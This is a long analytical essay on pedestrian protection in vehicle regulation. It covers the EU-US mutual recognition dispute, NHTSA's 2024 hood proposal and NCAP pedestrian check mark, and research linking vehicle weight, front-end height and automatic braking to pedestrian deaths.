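VDA says the redesigned fronts and "other measures" contributed to the decline. It cites similar trends in Japan, Australia and Canada, which it says have comparable legal requirements. But Australia had no pedestrian law in force, which suggests that deaths could fall without one, or that imported cars and ratings brought some of the benefit anyway.

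None of this shows that the law failed. An effect of 2% or 3% would be almost impossible to see in national totals but would still help many people. Pastor's comparison of individual crashes is better suited to finding such an effect, although he could not separate the law's effect from that of the ratings either.

### The trade deal with the United States

In April 2025 President Trump complained that foreign officials test cars by dropping a bowling ball on them from 20 feet and reject any car that dents a little. Streetsblog USA's *In Trade Deal With Trump, Europe Sells Out Its Pedestrians* (2025) quotes David Ward, a former head of the Global New Car Assessment Program, who replied that cars fail if the hood doesn't dent. A ball dropped from 20 feet does land at 39 km/h, which is close to the speed used in the actual tests.

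That August, the European Union and the United States published a joint statement on trade. They said they "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards" for cars. *US tariffs deal stokes 'monster' pick-up fears in Europe*, an AFP report, describes the text as non-binding.

This would mean accepting cars that had passed different tests, or none, unlike recognition under the UN rules. According to ETSC's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*, the United States has no requirement to protect pedestrians' heads and legs, although NHTSA proposed one in September 2024. American carmakers also certify their own vehicles and do not need an authority's approval before selling them. A pickup with a stiff, untested front could be legal in Europe because it was legal in the United States.

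Safety groups objected immediately. In *Mutual recognition deal with U.S. will cost lives on Europe's roads* (2025), Antonio Avenoso, who runs ETSC, called the pledge a political choice that put trade convenience ahead of lives. In *European Commission reneges on road safety promises*, the European Cyclists' Federation called on the Commission to retract the clause.

Cities and campaigners also wrote to European lawmakers. Transport & Environment's *Accepting US car standards would risk European lives* reports that their letter compared a 36% fall in European road deaths since 2010 with a 30% rise in the United States, where pedestrian deaths rose by 80%. These figures are a good reason to be wary of copying American road safety policy as a whole, but they don't show what would happen if Europe dropped its hood tests, because Europe and the United States also differ in their roads, speeds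 and mix of vehicles.

There is also a case for recognition. Separate standards cost carmakers money, and The Spokesman-Review reports that recognition could save European companies from installing larger bumpers, stronger protection against rear-end collisions and some electronic features. American rules aren't always weaker. The standard for automatic emergency braking, due to apply from September 2029 if it survives a court challenge, is stricter than Europe's.

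Trump was also right that pedestrian rules can keep cars out of a market. A 2011 article in *Automotive News Europe*, which McQuistion and Flanders cite, said the rules had helped keep Chinese carmakers out of Europe because they required longer fronts, which cost more to build. But European carmakers had to meet the same rules, and had tried to keep them from becoming law.

Ordinary cars would probably change little at first. Carmakers have already designed their European models to pass the pedestrian test, and saving €27 a car would hardly justify redesigning the front end. The greater risk comes from large American pickups, which were designed for a market with no such test.

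A few of these pickups already reach Europe through individual vehicle approval, a procedure for unusual or low-volume imports that lets them skip some of the normal requirements. Imports of the Ford F-150, Chevrolet Silverado and GMC Sierra 1500 rose from 157 in 2019 to about 1,700 in 2024, according to Transport & Environment's *EU cave in on vehicle trade rules will cost European lives*. About 7,000 large American pickups and SUVs were sold in the European Union in 2024, fewer than one in a thousand new cars. Full recognition would remove the need for individual approval, and sales could grow much faster.

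The Commission has been trying to tighten individual approval while negotiating recognition. In December 2025 a group representing GM, Ford and Stellantis (which owns Ram) asked the US government to stop the tighter rules, arguing that they contradicted the trade deal. Just Auto's *EU rules draw US automaker pushback* reports that Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, said the changes could put the deal at risk.

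Lucien Mathieu of Transport & Environment replied that Ram should meet the European pedestrian standards, as the Toyota Hilux and Ford Ranger already do. His argument is strong because the rules clearly don't exclude pickups as a class. But a carmaker may not redesign a much larger truck for a few thousand European sales a year.

When WardsAuto asked the Commission about recognition after the December letter, the two sides had still not agreed on it. A spokesperson said Europe would change its approval rules once they did. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a further step toward putting the wider trade deal into force, according to Avto-magazin's *Evropa naredila pomemben korak za preprečitev nadaljnih trgovinskih sporov, a napetosti ostajajo* (2026). But the joint statement did not by itself exempt American cars from the pedestrian tests, and mass-market models still have to pass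 them.

The tighter rules on individual approval were also unfinished. In July 2026, an EU representative told a World Trade Organization committee that the Commission expected to adopt them in the second half of the year, according to the Romanian news report *UE pregătește o interdicție care îi va nemulțumi pe șoferi*. There was no agreed starting date, and European experts were considering longer transition periods for some requirements, including pedestrian protection.

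## Pedestrian protection in the United States

American law requires seat belts and front airbags in every new car, but it has never required a hood or bumper that does less harm to pedestrians. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Pedestrian Head Protection* (2024) proposed the first such requirement, for hoods only. The earlier federal standards that helped pedestrians required backup cameras in new cars and stop arms on school buses, and prohibited sharp points or edges on outside mirrors.

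### Speed governors and lawsuits

Americans tried to make cars less dangerous to pedestrians decades before they required seat belts. In the 1920s, campaigners in Cincinnati proposed a local law requiring every car in the city to have a governor, a device that keeps a car below a set speed. Car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned against it, and the city's voters defeated it (Peter Norton, *Fighting Traffic*).

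A speed governor could have protected pedestrians better than a softer hood. Under the head-injury formula used in crash tests, halving the impact speed cuts the injury score to a sixteenth, if the hood gives way by the same distance. But buyers gain little from a softer hood, while a governor makes the car worse at something they want it to do. Requiring governors would not have changed that, just as requiring the ignition interlock in every car did not make drivers like it.

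Cincinnati's voters rejected the law even though they were pedestrians themselves. A worthwhile mandate may still fail, especially when the businesses that oppose it are better organized than the people it would protect.

Injured people can also sue carmakers, and the threat of damages gives carmakers a reason to prevent harm that the price of a car doesn't reflect. Before Congress passed the auto safety act in 1966, courts were generally unreceptive to claims by people outside the car. In *Hatch v. Ford Motor Co.*, a child injured an eye on the ornament at the front of a parked car. In *Kahn v. Chrysler Corp.*, a child rode a bicycle into a parked car's tail fin. Both claims failed because the courts held that carmakers had no duty to make a car safe to run into.

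Soon after the act, occupants fared better in court. In *Larsen v. General Motors Corp.*, a federal appeals court let a driver sue over a steering column that had struck his head in a collision. GM argued that cars are not meant to be crashed. The court answered that crashes are a foreseeable part of driving, so carmakers must take reasonable care to limit the injuries their designs cause.

That reasoning also covers people outside the car, because carmakers can foresee that some of their cars will hit pedestrians. In *Passwaters v. General Motors Corp.*, the same court later let a motorcycle passenger sue over ornamental blades that stuck out from a car's wheel cover. So courts did not permanently exclude people outside the car, but suing over a stiff hood is probably much harder than suing over a blade. A stiff hood looks like any other, and the pedestrian would have to show that a softer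 one would have reduced the injuries from a crash that the driver may have caused.

### Two plans that NHTSA dropped

In January 1981 NHTSA proposed a limit on the force that a bumper could exert on an adult's lower leg at 20 mph, which would have required carmakers to use softer bumpers. NHTSA eventually decided that such bumpers were not practicable and ended the proposal in April 1991.

State Farm could challenge the withdrawal of the airbag rule because that rule was already final. The bumper rule was only a proposal, so NHTSA could leave it unfinished for ten years without removing any existing protection.

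NHTSA then considered a standard for hoods and held a public meeting on it in August 1991. Every carmaker that responded said it would have to make at least some major design changes. NHTSA dropped the plan, citing the cost of redesign and its uncertainty about the benefits. It also pointed to other ways to protect pedestrians, including better roads, enforcement aimed at pedestrians' behavior, and technology that helps drivers avoid crashes. In December 1991, Congress required airbags for both front seats.

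Carmakers may have exaggerated the difficulty. NHTSA later tested two large pickups built for the US market, which had no pedestrian standard: a 2003 Dodge Ram and a 2005 Chevrolet Silverado. No head impact on either truck exceeded the limits that NHTSA proposed in 2024. These are only two trucks, built more than a decade after the meeting, but the results make it hard to argue that large vehicles can't meet such limits.

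After 1991 NHTSA worked on pedestrian protection mostly through international research. In 1998 the United States was the first country to sign the agreement under which governments write common vehicle standards at the United Nations. NHTSA helped write the UN standard on pedestrian protection. A country that votes for a standard under this agreement has to start its own process for adopting it but does not have to finish that process. NHTSA published its proposal for pedestrian protection about 15 years after the UN standard appeared.

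### The 2024 proposal

The proposed rule would apply to cars, SUVs, pickups and vans weighing up to 10,000 pounds fully loaded. Testers would fire child and adult headforms at the hood to simulate a collision at 25 mph. NHTSA chose this speed because about 70% of pedestrian injuries happen at or below it.

The head injury criterion (HIC) would have to stay below 1,000 on about two-thirds of the hood. On the rest it could reach 1,700, because some hard parts under the hood are difficult to move. NHTSA associates an HIC of 1,000 with an 11% risk of severe brain injury and 1,700 with a 36% risk.

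Testers find the area to test by holding a wire against the ground below the bumper and pulling it taut up the front of the vehicle and over the hood. The length of wire needed to reach a point shows roughly how tall a pedestrian would have to be to hit their head there. Testers use the child headform up to 1.7 meters along the wire and the adult headform beyond that. This method adjusts for the height of the vehicle, but on a tall pickup a child's head may hit the grille, which the proposed tests do not cover. NHTSA asked for comments on extending the tests to the grilles of large vehicles.

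NHTSA estimated the cost at only $2.86 to $3.50 per car and $3.29 to $4.08 per light truck, a category that includes SUVs and vans. This is far below the British estimate of €27 to €47 per vehicle, probably in part because many vehicles would need no changes. Most American models that share a design with cars sold abroad already have hoods designed to the UN standard, so European and Japanese rules also protect pedestrians in the United States. The main exceptions are large pickups and large SUVs, which made up about 22% of new passenger vehicles in 2020.

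The proposal would probably require real changes to those vehicles. For the others, it would stop carmakers from going back to stiffer hoods, which no American law currently prevents.

NHTSA estimated that the rule would prevent about 67 deaths a year, after subtracting those that automatic braking should prevent anyway. Some of the people it saved would still be injured, so the number of injuries would rise slightly. To compare costs with benefits, NHTSA converted injuries into fractions of a life and gave less weight to benefits that come later:

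| | Future discounted at 3% a year | Future discounted at 7% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $60 million | $49 million |
| Equivalent lives saved | 55 | 44 |
| Cost per equivalent life saved | $1.1 million | $1.1 million |
| Value of the benefits | $654 million | $530 million |

The benefits are worth about 11 times the cost. In the adoption condition, *c* is about $4 for a light truck, and *e*, the benefit to strangers, is more than $40.

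Many buyers would probably pay $4 for a softer hood that made their truck less likely to kill a pedestrian, but dealers don't offer one as an option, and few buyers would notice the difference. A carmaker that sells a million trucks a year saves about $4 million by not softening the hoods and probably loses almost no customers.

### Too strict and too narrow

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers and their suppliers, started lobbying over the details before NHTSA published the proposal. It wrote to the agency in July 2022 and met with it that December. The alliance wanted NHTSA to interpret the UN standard in line with a particular amendment. NHTSA opposed that amendment because it could reduce the area of the hood that carmakers had to test.

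NHTSA kept its own interpretation. It also noted that its proposal would apply the HIC limit of 1,000 to a larger area than the version of the UN standard used in Europe does, which made the proposal stricter than European law on this point.

In other ways it was much narrower. It included no leg tests and did not cover the windshield, which Europe has added to its own head-impact zone. NHTSA had estimated in a study that the head test could contribute 38% of the potential reduction in serious and fatal injuries, the upper-leg test 25% and the lower-leg test 38%. Leaving out the leg tests therefore gave up more than half of the possible benefit, although the head test mattered much more for the most severe injuries.

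The rule would also prevent less than 1% of American pedestrian deaths, which reached 7,522 in 2022. In collisions at 25 mph, only about 15% of the pedestrians who die hit their head on the top of the hood. Many others die in faster collisions, where a softer hood helps less.

Pastor estimated a much larger reduction for Germany, 6% if every car scored 22 points. But his score included the leg tests, while NHTSA counted only head injuries and accounted for automatic braking. Many American cars also already have softer hoods, so a new rule can achieve less.

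Critics are right that the proposal is too narrow, but that is a reason to add leg and grille tests, not to reject the hood test. Saving 67 people a year for $60 million is worthwhile even if the test prevents none of the other 7,455 pedestrian deaths.

The comment period closed in November 2024. As of early October 2026, NHTSA appears to have neither issued a final rule nor withdrawn the proposal. If it published a final rule before the end of 2026, most carmakers would have until September 2029 to comply.

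A final rule would also make the trade dispute with Europe easier to resolve, because the United States would then have a hood test for Europe to recognize.

### A check mark for pedestrian protection

While the proposed rule was pending, NHTSA added pedestrian protection to the information it gives car buyers, but this also took years. NHTSA had discussed rating cars on pedestrian protection in 2015, according to NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents. In 2021, Congress required NHTSA to include the safety of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users in its ratings program, and NHTSA decided how to do so in November 2024.

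The resulting test is much broader than the proposed rule. NHTSA (2024) adopted most of Euro NCAP's methods, including both leg tests and head impacts on the windshield. A car can earn up to 36 points, half for the head tests and a quarter for each leg test. At each spot the headform hits, the car gets full marks for an HIC of 650 or less and none for 1,700 or more. A car passes with at least 21.6 points, or 60%, the same share that Euro NCAP began requiring for five stars in 2012.

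Carmakers submit their own results, whereas NHTSA had always run the tests behind its crash ratings itself. They can use computer simulations if they also provide physical tests showing that the simulations are accurate. NHTSA then checks some of the vehicles. It tests head impacts at ten spots and uses the results to correct the carmaker's scores if necessary. It replaces the carmaker's leg results with its own.

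The program was due to start with the 2026 models. In April 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked for a delay of at least a year. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) summarizes the alliance's complaints. NHTSA had not published its test procedures, so carmakers could not be sure which tests they had to pass. They needed time to buy equipment and redesign cars but had less than a year's notice. The alliance also argued that buyers would learn little from a pass or fail, because a car that barely passed would look the same as one that did very well.

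NHTSA postponed the program to the 2027 models. The complaint about test procedures was fair, since carmakers could have paid for tests that NHTSA later refused to accept. NHTSA still offered early credit on 2026 models for driver-assistance features, including automatic braking for pedestrians, but not for softer hoods and bumpers, because carmakers did not yet have the final procedure for testing them.

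The alliance was also right that a pass mark, like Euro NCAP's five-star threshold, gives carmakers no reason to improve a car that already passes. NHTSA agreed that comparative ratings would be useful and said the pass mark was temporary, but did not want to wait for research on a better system.

The first results came out on September 18, 2026. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, 102 models from 10 manufacturers passed. A yellow box on each vehicle's page shows one of four outcomes: passed, failed, results pending, or no results submitted by the carmaker.

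This is a substantial number for a first round, but it is little evidence of how much safer the ratings have made American cars. Carmakers had the most reason to submit models they expected to pass, and many of these may already have met European requirements. The results will be more informative if carmakers later submit large pickups, or if buyers start to treat "not submitted" as a bad sign.

### Whether the check mark will change cars

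NHTSA expects the check mark to work for pedestrian protection because vehicles changed rapidly after it introduced similar marks. When it added forward collision warning to the program in 2011, about 6% of vehicles had a system that met its requirements, and 92% did in 2023. Automatic braking for imminent crashes went from less than 5% of vehicles in 2017 to more than 80% of 2023 models.

A collision warning helps drivers avoid damage and injury to themselves, so many buyers would want one even without a check mark. Carmakers had also voluntarily committed in 2016 to making automatic braking for other vehicles standard. Softer hoods don't appeal to buyers in this way, and twelve years of separate pedestrian scores in Europe did little to change that.

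In its own proposal for a hood standard, NHTSA is also less confident about what ratings can do. It argues that only a mandate can cover every vehicle, since only about 70% of vehicles had electronic stability control or rear cameras while those features were part of the ratings program. A gap like this matters more for hoods than for stability control, which a careful buyer can look for, because pedestrians have no choice over which car hits them.

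Europe's pedestrian scores improved faster once they counted toward a car's star rating. The American check mark for pedestrian protection is separate from the stars, so a car can fail the pedestrian test and keep a five-star rating. The check mark's effect depends on how much buyers will pay for it alone, or on how much bad publicity a failure brings. Softer hoods are cheap, so even a weak incentive might be enough to get manufacturers to fit them on some models.

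Congress told NHTSA in 2021 to include the new features in each vehicle's overall rating. That could give American carmakers an incentive like the one in Europe, but the change keeps getting delayed. In August 2026 NHTSA proposed a new schedule that would delay the updated overall ratings, the pedestrian protection ratings and the new window sticker by two years, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), a summary of the notice. Comments are due by October 16, 2026.

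NHTSA has proposed another check mark, for cars that brake automatically for pedestrians behind them when reversing. It asked for comments in May (*New Car Assessment Program*, 2026) and later extended the deadline to August 26 at the carmakers' request (NHTSA, 2026).

PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Eyes Pedestrian Braking Scores for New Cars* (2026) describes a test in which a car would have to back up at 2.5 and 5 mph and stop without touching a mannequin the size of an adult or a two-year-old. The car would have to pass in all 20 test conditions, with the mannequin either standing still or moving. Crashes while backing up killed an average of 69 people a year from 2017 to 2022, including 36 pedestrians.

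Small children are overrepresented among the victims of reversing cars. Some are presumably the driver's own, which gives parents a personal reason to want rear braking. Carmakers may therefore find rear braking easier to sell than a softer hood, even though both protect people outside the car.

### Why more pedestrians are dying

Deaths inside and outside American vehicles have moved in opposite directions since the start of the century:

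| Year | Deaths of people in passenger vehicles | Pedestrian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 32,225 | 4,739 |
| 2020 | 25,536 | 6,516 |
| 2021 | 26,325 | 7,388 |

The lack of a pedestrian standard can help explain why the number of pedestrian deaths is high, since it may have let carmakers add protection for their customers and neglect everyone else. But it can't by itself explain why the number rose, because the United States had no such standard in 2000 either.

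The timing also points to other causes. Pedestrian deaths were slightly lower in 2013 (4,779) than in 2001 (4,901). According to NHTSA, they then rose 57%, to 7,522 in 2022. By Pastor's estimate, the lack of better hoods and bumpers can account for only a small part of an increase that large.

Some of the rise was too fast for changes in vehicles to explain. Pedestrian deaths increased by 13% from 2020 to 2021, while most of the cars on the road stayed the same. Total traffic deaths also rose sharply after the Covid-19 pandemic began, which suggests that people were driving more, or more dangerously. TimesLIVE's *Tesla Model Y first vehicle to pass new US driver-assistance tests* (2026) reports that pedestrian deaths in 2022 were the highest since 1981, but that total traffic deaths in 2025 were the lowest since 2019. Pedestrian deaths may therefore have fallen too.

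Roads and driver attention affect pedestrian safety. NHTSA's proposal for hoods describes five common types of crash. In the first two, a pedestrian appears suddenly in the middle of a block, often from between parked cars. These two types differ only in whether the driver hits the pedestrian in the first or second half of the road. In the third, a pedestrian runs or steps out unexpectedly at an intersection. In the fourth, one driver stops to let a pedestrian cross, and the stopped car hides the pedestrian from a driver in the next lane. In the fifth, a driver concentrating on a turn or a merge doesn't see the pedestrian in front of the car.

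Slower traffic and clearer views at crossings could prevent many of these crashes, but a softer hood could not prevent any. Researchers were already describing such crashes in 1971, so these crashes alone don't explain why deaths rose after 2013, unless drivers became less attentive or more people began walking along dangerous roads. Road deaths in Europe fell while American pedestrian deaths rose, and Europeans have phones too, so phones may not explain the rise, though they are an obvious possible cause.

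American vehicles also changed during those years. Light trucks rose from 52% of new light vehicles sold in 2011 to 77% in 2020.

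## Large vehicles and automatic braking

When people choose a car for their own safety, they also affect the safety of others. Many families buy SUVs and other light trucks partly for safety, but these vehicles put people in smaller cars at greater risk. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) also appeals to buyers who want to be safe, and it protects the people in front of the car too.

### What a heavy vehicle does to a lighter one

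White (2004), in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, estimated that replacing a million cars with light trucks killed between 34 and 93 more people a year in cars, on foot, or on bicycles and motorcycles. According to Tyndall (2024), in *The Effect of Front-end Vehicle Height on Pedestrian Death Risk*, White found that for each life saved by a driver switching to a light truck, 4.3 other people died.

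An earlier version, White (2002), used a national sample of police-reported crashes from 1995 to 1999, including about 136,000 two-vehicle crashes that involved a car. White estimated how much more often people in the car died when the other vehicle was bigger. She allowed for speeding, negligence, weather, seat belt use and the drivers' ages, then scaled the results up to the whole country. By her estimate, replacing cars with light trucks led to 3,700 more crashes a year that killed somebody outside the truck, and prevented 1,400 that would have killed somebody inside it.

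That ratio is only about 2½ to 1, so the exact trade-off is uncertain. In the earlier version, the effect of SUVs on deaths in cars was also too small to distinguish from zero, although the effect of pickups and vans was clear.

White's data listed types of vehicle but not their weights. Anderson and Auffhammer (2011), in *Pounds that Kill*, used vehicle identification numbers to look up each vehicle's weight. According to NBER's *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities*, their data set covered 4.8 million collisions, all those reported by police in eight states during the study period. They found that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raised the chance of a death in the struck vehicle by 47%. The risk was higher still if the striking vehicle was a light truck, even at the same weight.

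Dangerous driving by people who buy heavy vehicles does not seem to explain Anderson and Auffhammer's results. If it did, crashes between two equally heavy vehicles should be deadlier than crashes between two equally light ones, and they found no such pattern. Their estimate also changed little when they compared vehicles of the same make and model, or when they used the number of people in the striking vehicle as the source of extra weight, since passengers make a vehicle heavier without changing its design.

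The 2014 version of *Pounds That Kill* puts the increase at 40% to 50% and the total cost to other people at $136 billion a year, equivalent to a gasoline tax of $0.97 a gallon. Pigou wanted to tax this kind of harm. A gasoline tax would do so only roughly, but owners of heavier vehicles would pay more because their vehicles burn more fuel.

In principle, lawsuits and insurance could have the same effect. If drivers of heavy vehicles had to pay for the deaths they caused, they would consider that cost when choosing what to buy. But drivers are liable only if they were negligent, and most could not pay anyway. The US Department of Transportation valued a life at $5.8 million, while only 7% of American families had a net worth above $1 million in 2001. Forty-four states set the minimum liability coverage at $25,000 or less per injured person, and two required none.

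### The arms race

White called the result an arms race because each heavy vehicle on the road gives other buyers a reason to get one too. Suppose two buyers are certain to crash into each other. In an illustration of White's, a crash costs $15 in total between two light vehicles, $10 between two heavy ones and $25 between one of each. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the person in the light vehicle bears $22 of that $25, and that a heavy vehicle costs $4 more to buy and run. The buyers then face these costs:

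| | Second buyer chooses light | Second buyer chooses heavy |
|---|---|---|
| First buyer chooses light | $7.50 each | First pays $22, second pays $7 |
| First buyer chooses heavy | First pays $7, second pays $22 | $9 each |

The first buyer saves 50 cents by choosing a heavy vehicle if the second chooses a light one, and $13 if the second chooses a heavy one. So both choose heavy vehicles and pay $9, although they would have paid $7.50 if both had chosen light ones.

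In this example, the crash between two heavy vehicles is the cheapest kind. The buyers lose because each spends $4 on size. If size cost only $2, they would pay $7 each and the arms race would leave them both better off. Anderson and Auffhammer make a similar argument about real vehicles: the main waste is the money people spend on building and running larger ones, and making the whole fleet lighter might not change the number of deaths much.

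Some economists have therefore defended heavy vehicles. White cites Crandall and Graham's argument that American fuel economy standards caused 2,200 to 3,900 additional deaths over ten years, because carmakers met them by making cars lighter. She replies that the effect of extra weight depends on the mix of light and heavy vehicles on the road. In her illustration of a town with ten crashes a year, the annual cost is $150 if every vehicle is light and $100 if every vehicle is heavy, but it peaks at $190 when 40% are heavy. By the same formula, the cost falls back to $150 when 80% are heavy.

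However, White treats pedestrians as ultra-light vehicles, so no fleet is ever uniform in weight. Two buyers who both choose heavy vehicles may cancel out each other's advantage, but they don't reduce the danger to pedestrians.

Shill blames both the market and the regulator. According to The Regulatory Review's *Solving the Pedestrian Safety Crisis*, he argues that American buyers have come to prefer larger vehicles, and carmakers supply them because they earn more on each one. NHTSA has not stopped this, in his view, because it focuses on the welfare of consumers. He traces this focus partly to the mid-twentieth-century safety movement, which campaigned for drivers. He points out that the agency's mandate under the 1966 auto safety act is to protect "the public," so it could protect pedestrians without a new law.

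The average new vehicle's weight rose from 3,228 pounds in 1980, after a sharp fall in the late 1970s, to a record 4,371 pounds in 2023, according to federal figures reported by WardsAuto.

But buyers may be paying for protection they don't get. *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that extra weight helps occupants a great deal in vehicles lighter than average but hardly at all in heavier ones. Autobody News' *Bigger Isn’t Always Better for Crash Safety, IIHS Study Shows* gives the average as about 4,000 pounds. Below that, each extra 500 pounds prevented 17 driver deaths for every million vehicles on the road for a year.

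Informing buyers could therefore help protect third parties here, although it couldn't with softer hoods. A buyer who learns that a 6,000-pound SUV is hardly safer for its occupants than a 4,500-pound one has a selfish reason to choose the smaller one, which also benefits everyone else. But many people also buy large vehicles for space, towing or looks, and safety statistics won't change their minds.

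### How SUVs became less dangerous to cars

White's figures are for vehicles from the 1990s, which were dangerous partly because of their shape. Cars have structures behind the front bumper that absorb crash energy, but the front ends of older SUVs were so high that they often missed these structures and struck weaker parts of the car.

In December 2003 the carmakers' trade association and IIHS announced a voluntary commitment to reduce this mismatch. The Auto Channel's *Automakers Enhance Occupant Safety With New Voluntary Commitment* (2003) reports that the participating companies accounted for nearly all US vehicle sales.

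*Evaluation of the Enhancing Vehicle-to-Vehicle Crash Compatibility Agreement* (Greenwell, 2012) describes two ways a light truck could meet the carmakers' commitment. At least half of its main energy-absorbing structure could overlap at least half of the zone where car bumpers sit, 16 to 20 inches above the ground. If not, it needed a second, lower structure, sometimes called a blocker beam, that reached down at least to the bottom of that zone. Carmakers had until September 2009 to comply and certified their own vehicles. They could exempt a vehicle if they decided that complying would severely compromise its practicality.

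In 2009 the industry announced that every vehicle covered by the commitment now met it (The Auto Channel, 2009). The achievement was smaller than it sounds because carmakers could themselves exempt vehicles, and some popular models, including the 2000 Ford F-150, had met the criteria before the industry made the commitment.

Greenwell evaluated the commitment for NHTSA by counting deaths in cars that had collided with particular models of pickup and SUV. For each model, he compared the last three model years before it met the standard with the first three afterward. He observed both groups in the same calendar years so that changes in roads or driving would affect them equally. Deaths in the cars fell by 8% overall. They fell by 17% in collisions with SUVs but rose by 5% in collisions with pickups, an increase that could easily have been chance. Greenwell concluded that the evidence favored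 the commitment but was not strong enough to settle whether it had worked.

The longer trend is more impressive. In 1989–1992, the death rate for car drivers was 132% higher in crashes with recent SUVs than in crashes with other recent cars, according to IIHS's *SUVs no longer pose outsize risk to car occupants*. The difference was 59% in 2009–2012 and 28% in 2013–2016.

In *Crash incompatibility between cars, SUVs, and pickups in 2017-2022*, Monfort updated the comparison using fatal crashes between vehicles up to four years old. Autobody News reports that for SUVs over 5,000 pounds, the extra risk to people in cars fell from 90% in 2011–2016 to 20% in 2017–2022. Pickups improved less, going from 2.5 times as likely as cars to kill someone in the other vehicle to almost twice as likely.

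The commitment can't explain all of the decline in the SUVs' extra risk, since side airbags and stronger bodies also helped the cars protect their occupants. But the decline is good evidence that the estimates from the 1990s no longer describe SUVs.

The commitment also fits the adoption condition poorly, because a lower beam on an SUV mainly protects people in other cars. Carmakers probably agreed to it partly because nearly all of them joined, so none could gain much by leaving the beam out. The same companies had also sold the cars those people were in, so the industry could present the commitment as protection for its customers, and it did. The announcement described the aim as "occupant protection," and the package included side airbags and other equipment that buyers of the struck cars would want. Carmakers also had reason to fear a federal rule, because the Senate had held a hearing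 on incompatibility that year.

Pedestrians were not among those customers. A blocker beam on a large vehicle helps protect people in a car because it meets the car's structure in a crash, but it doesn't lower the tall hood that hits a pedestrian.

### Taller fronts and pedestrians

A tall front is more likely than a low one to hit a pedestrian in the chest or head and to push the person under the vehicle.

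A vehicle's weight matters much less in a collision with a pedestrian than in one with another car, because any ordinary car is already far heavier than a person. Tyndall illustrates this with a simplified collision between two perfectly elastic objects. A 2,000 kg object moving at 45 mph would send a stationary 70 kg object off at 87 mph, and adding 1,000 kg to the heavier object would raise this only to 88 mph. IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians*, based on 202 crashes, also concentrated on height because weight is not a major factor.

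Tyndall tested the effect of vehicle front height using data on 3,375 American crashes from 2016 to 2021, each involving one vehicle and one pedestrian. He estimated the height of each vehicle's front from Canadian government data on vehicle dimensions. He allowed for the vehicle's speed, the speed limit, daylight, alcohol, and the age and sex of the people involved.

| Vehicle | Average front height | Pedestrians who died | Increase in risk over a car, after adjustment |
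|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 106 cm | 8.5% | |
| Compact SUV | 126 cm | 8.8% | 63% |
| Full-size SUV | 135 cm | 12.4% | 99% |
| Pickup | 136 cm | 11.9% | 68% |
| Van | 131 cm | 6.6% | 41% (not significant) |

Tyndall found that an extra 10 cm of front height raised a pedestrian's odds of death by 22%. For a pedestrian with the average 9.1% risk of death, that would mean a risk of about 10.9%. When he put height, weight and type of vehicle into the same calculation, only height remained statistically significant.

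Compact SUVs killed almost the same share of the pedestrians they hit as cars did, and the 63% figure appears only after adjusting for the circumstances of the crash. Light trucks hit pedestrians at an average of 21.1 mph, compared with 23.5 mph for cars, whereas risk compensation predicts that better-protected drivers will go faster. But police officers estimated the speeds, and three-quarters of the crashes in the original sample lacked speed or other information that Tyndall needed.

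Hu, Monfort and Cicchino (2024) reached a similar conclusion in a larger study that used a different measurement, *The association between passenger-vehicle front-end profiles and pedestrian injury severity*. They measured the fronts of 2,958 vehicles from photographs and matched them to 17,897 crashes in seven states. Vehicles with tall fronts, whether blunt or sloped, were about 45% more likely to kill the pedestrian than vehicles with low, sloping fronts.

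The slope of the front end mattered more at medium heights. IIHS's *Vehicles with higher, more vertical front ends pose greater risk to pedestrians* reports that vehicles with hoods 30 to 40 inches high and blunt fronts were 26% more likely to kill pedestrians, while those with sloping fronts were about as safe as low vehicles. A carmaker could therefore remove much of the extra danger of a medium-sized SUV by reshaping its front without making it smaller.

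Children are probably in the greatest danger. In Tyndall's data, an extra 10 cm of front-end height raised a child's risk of death by 81%, compared with 21% for adults under 65. Only 411 of the crashes involved children, so the true increase for them could plausibly be from about 20% to 170%.

Tyndall estimated that a limit of 1.25 meters on front height would have saved 509 pedestrians a year, or 293 if drivers of lower vehicles went faster. Carmakers would have to redesign the best-selling pickups, since recent versions of the Ford F-150 averaged 1.41 meters and the Chevrolet Silverado 1.44. Many compact SUVs, such as the Honda CR-V, would already comply. Even the lower estimate is more than four times the 67 deaths a year that NHTSA expects its hood standard to prevent, although buyers would resist a height limit far more.

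Vehicle size doesn't explain most of the rise in pedestrian deaths. Annual deaths increased by about 3,100 between 2010 and 2021. Tyndall's estimates imply that there would have been 749 to 1,179 fewer deaths in 2021 if every light truck had been a car. Many light trucks were already on the road in 2010, so the growth in their numbers since then probably accounts for well under a third of the increase.

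### Braking for pedestrians with the same equipment

AEB can protect a pedestrian more than a lower hood can, because it may prevent the collision entirely. Even when it doesn't, slowing the vehicle can make the impact much less deadly. In Tyndall's data, a vehicle traveling at 40 mph was about twice as likely to kill a pedestrian as one at 30 mph. If braking had the same effect as driving slower from the start, a pickup that slowed from 40 to 30 mph would be less deadly than a car that stayed at 40.

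Buyers have their own reasons to want AEB, since hitting another car is expensive and can injure them. The system needs sensors to monitor the road and a computer that can apply the brakes. Once a car has these, carmakers can often use them to detect pedestrians too.

Sharing the hardware makes pedestrian protection cheaper to add. Suppose the sensors and controls cost $200, and buyers would pay $300 to avoid hitting other cars. Suppose pedestrian detection costs another $10 and buyers value it at $20, the same value they placed on the softer hood in the earlier example. Almost nobody would pay $210 for pedestrian braking as a separate device, but buyers would pay an extra $10 to add it to a system they already want.

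The American market seems to have worked this way. McQuistion and Flanders looked at the 40 best-selling models in the United States each year from 2011 to 2022 and found that pedestrian AEB was spreading among them at an increasing rate, while active hoods, which unlike AEB do not benefit the driver, were not.

AEB spread quickly after carmakers committed in 2016 to making it standard, but that promise was much easier to keep than one to soften hoods would have been. AEB that braked for other vehicles protected buyers from crashes they wanted to avoid, and carmakers could use NHTSA's check mark to advertise it. It's hard to tell how much the promise added to the effect that buyer demand and safety ratings would have had anyway.

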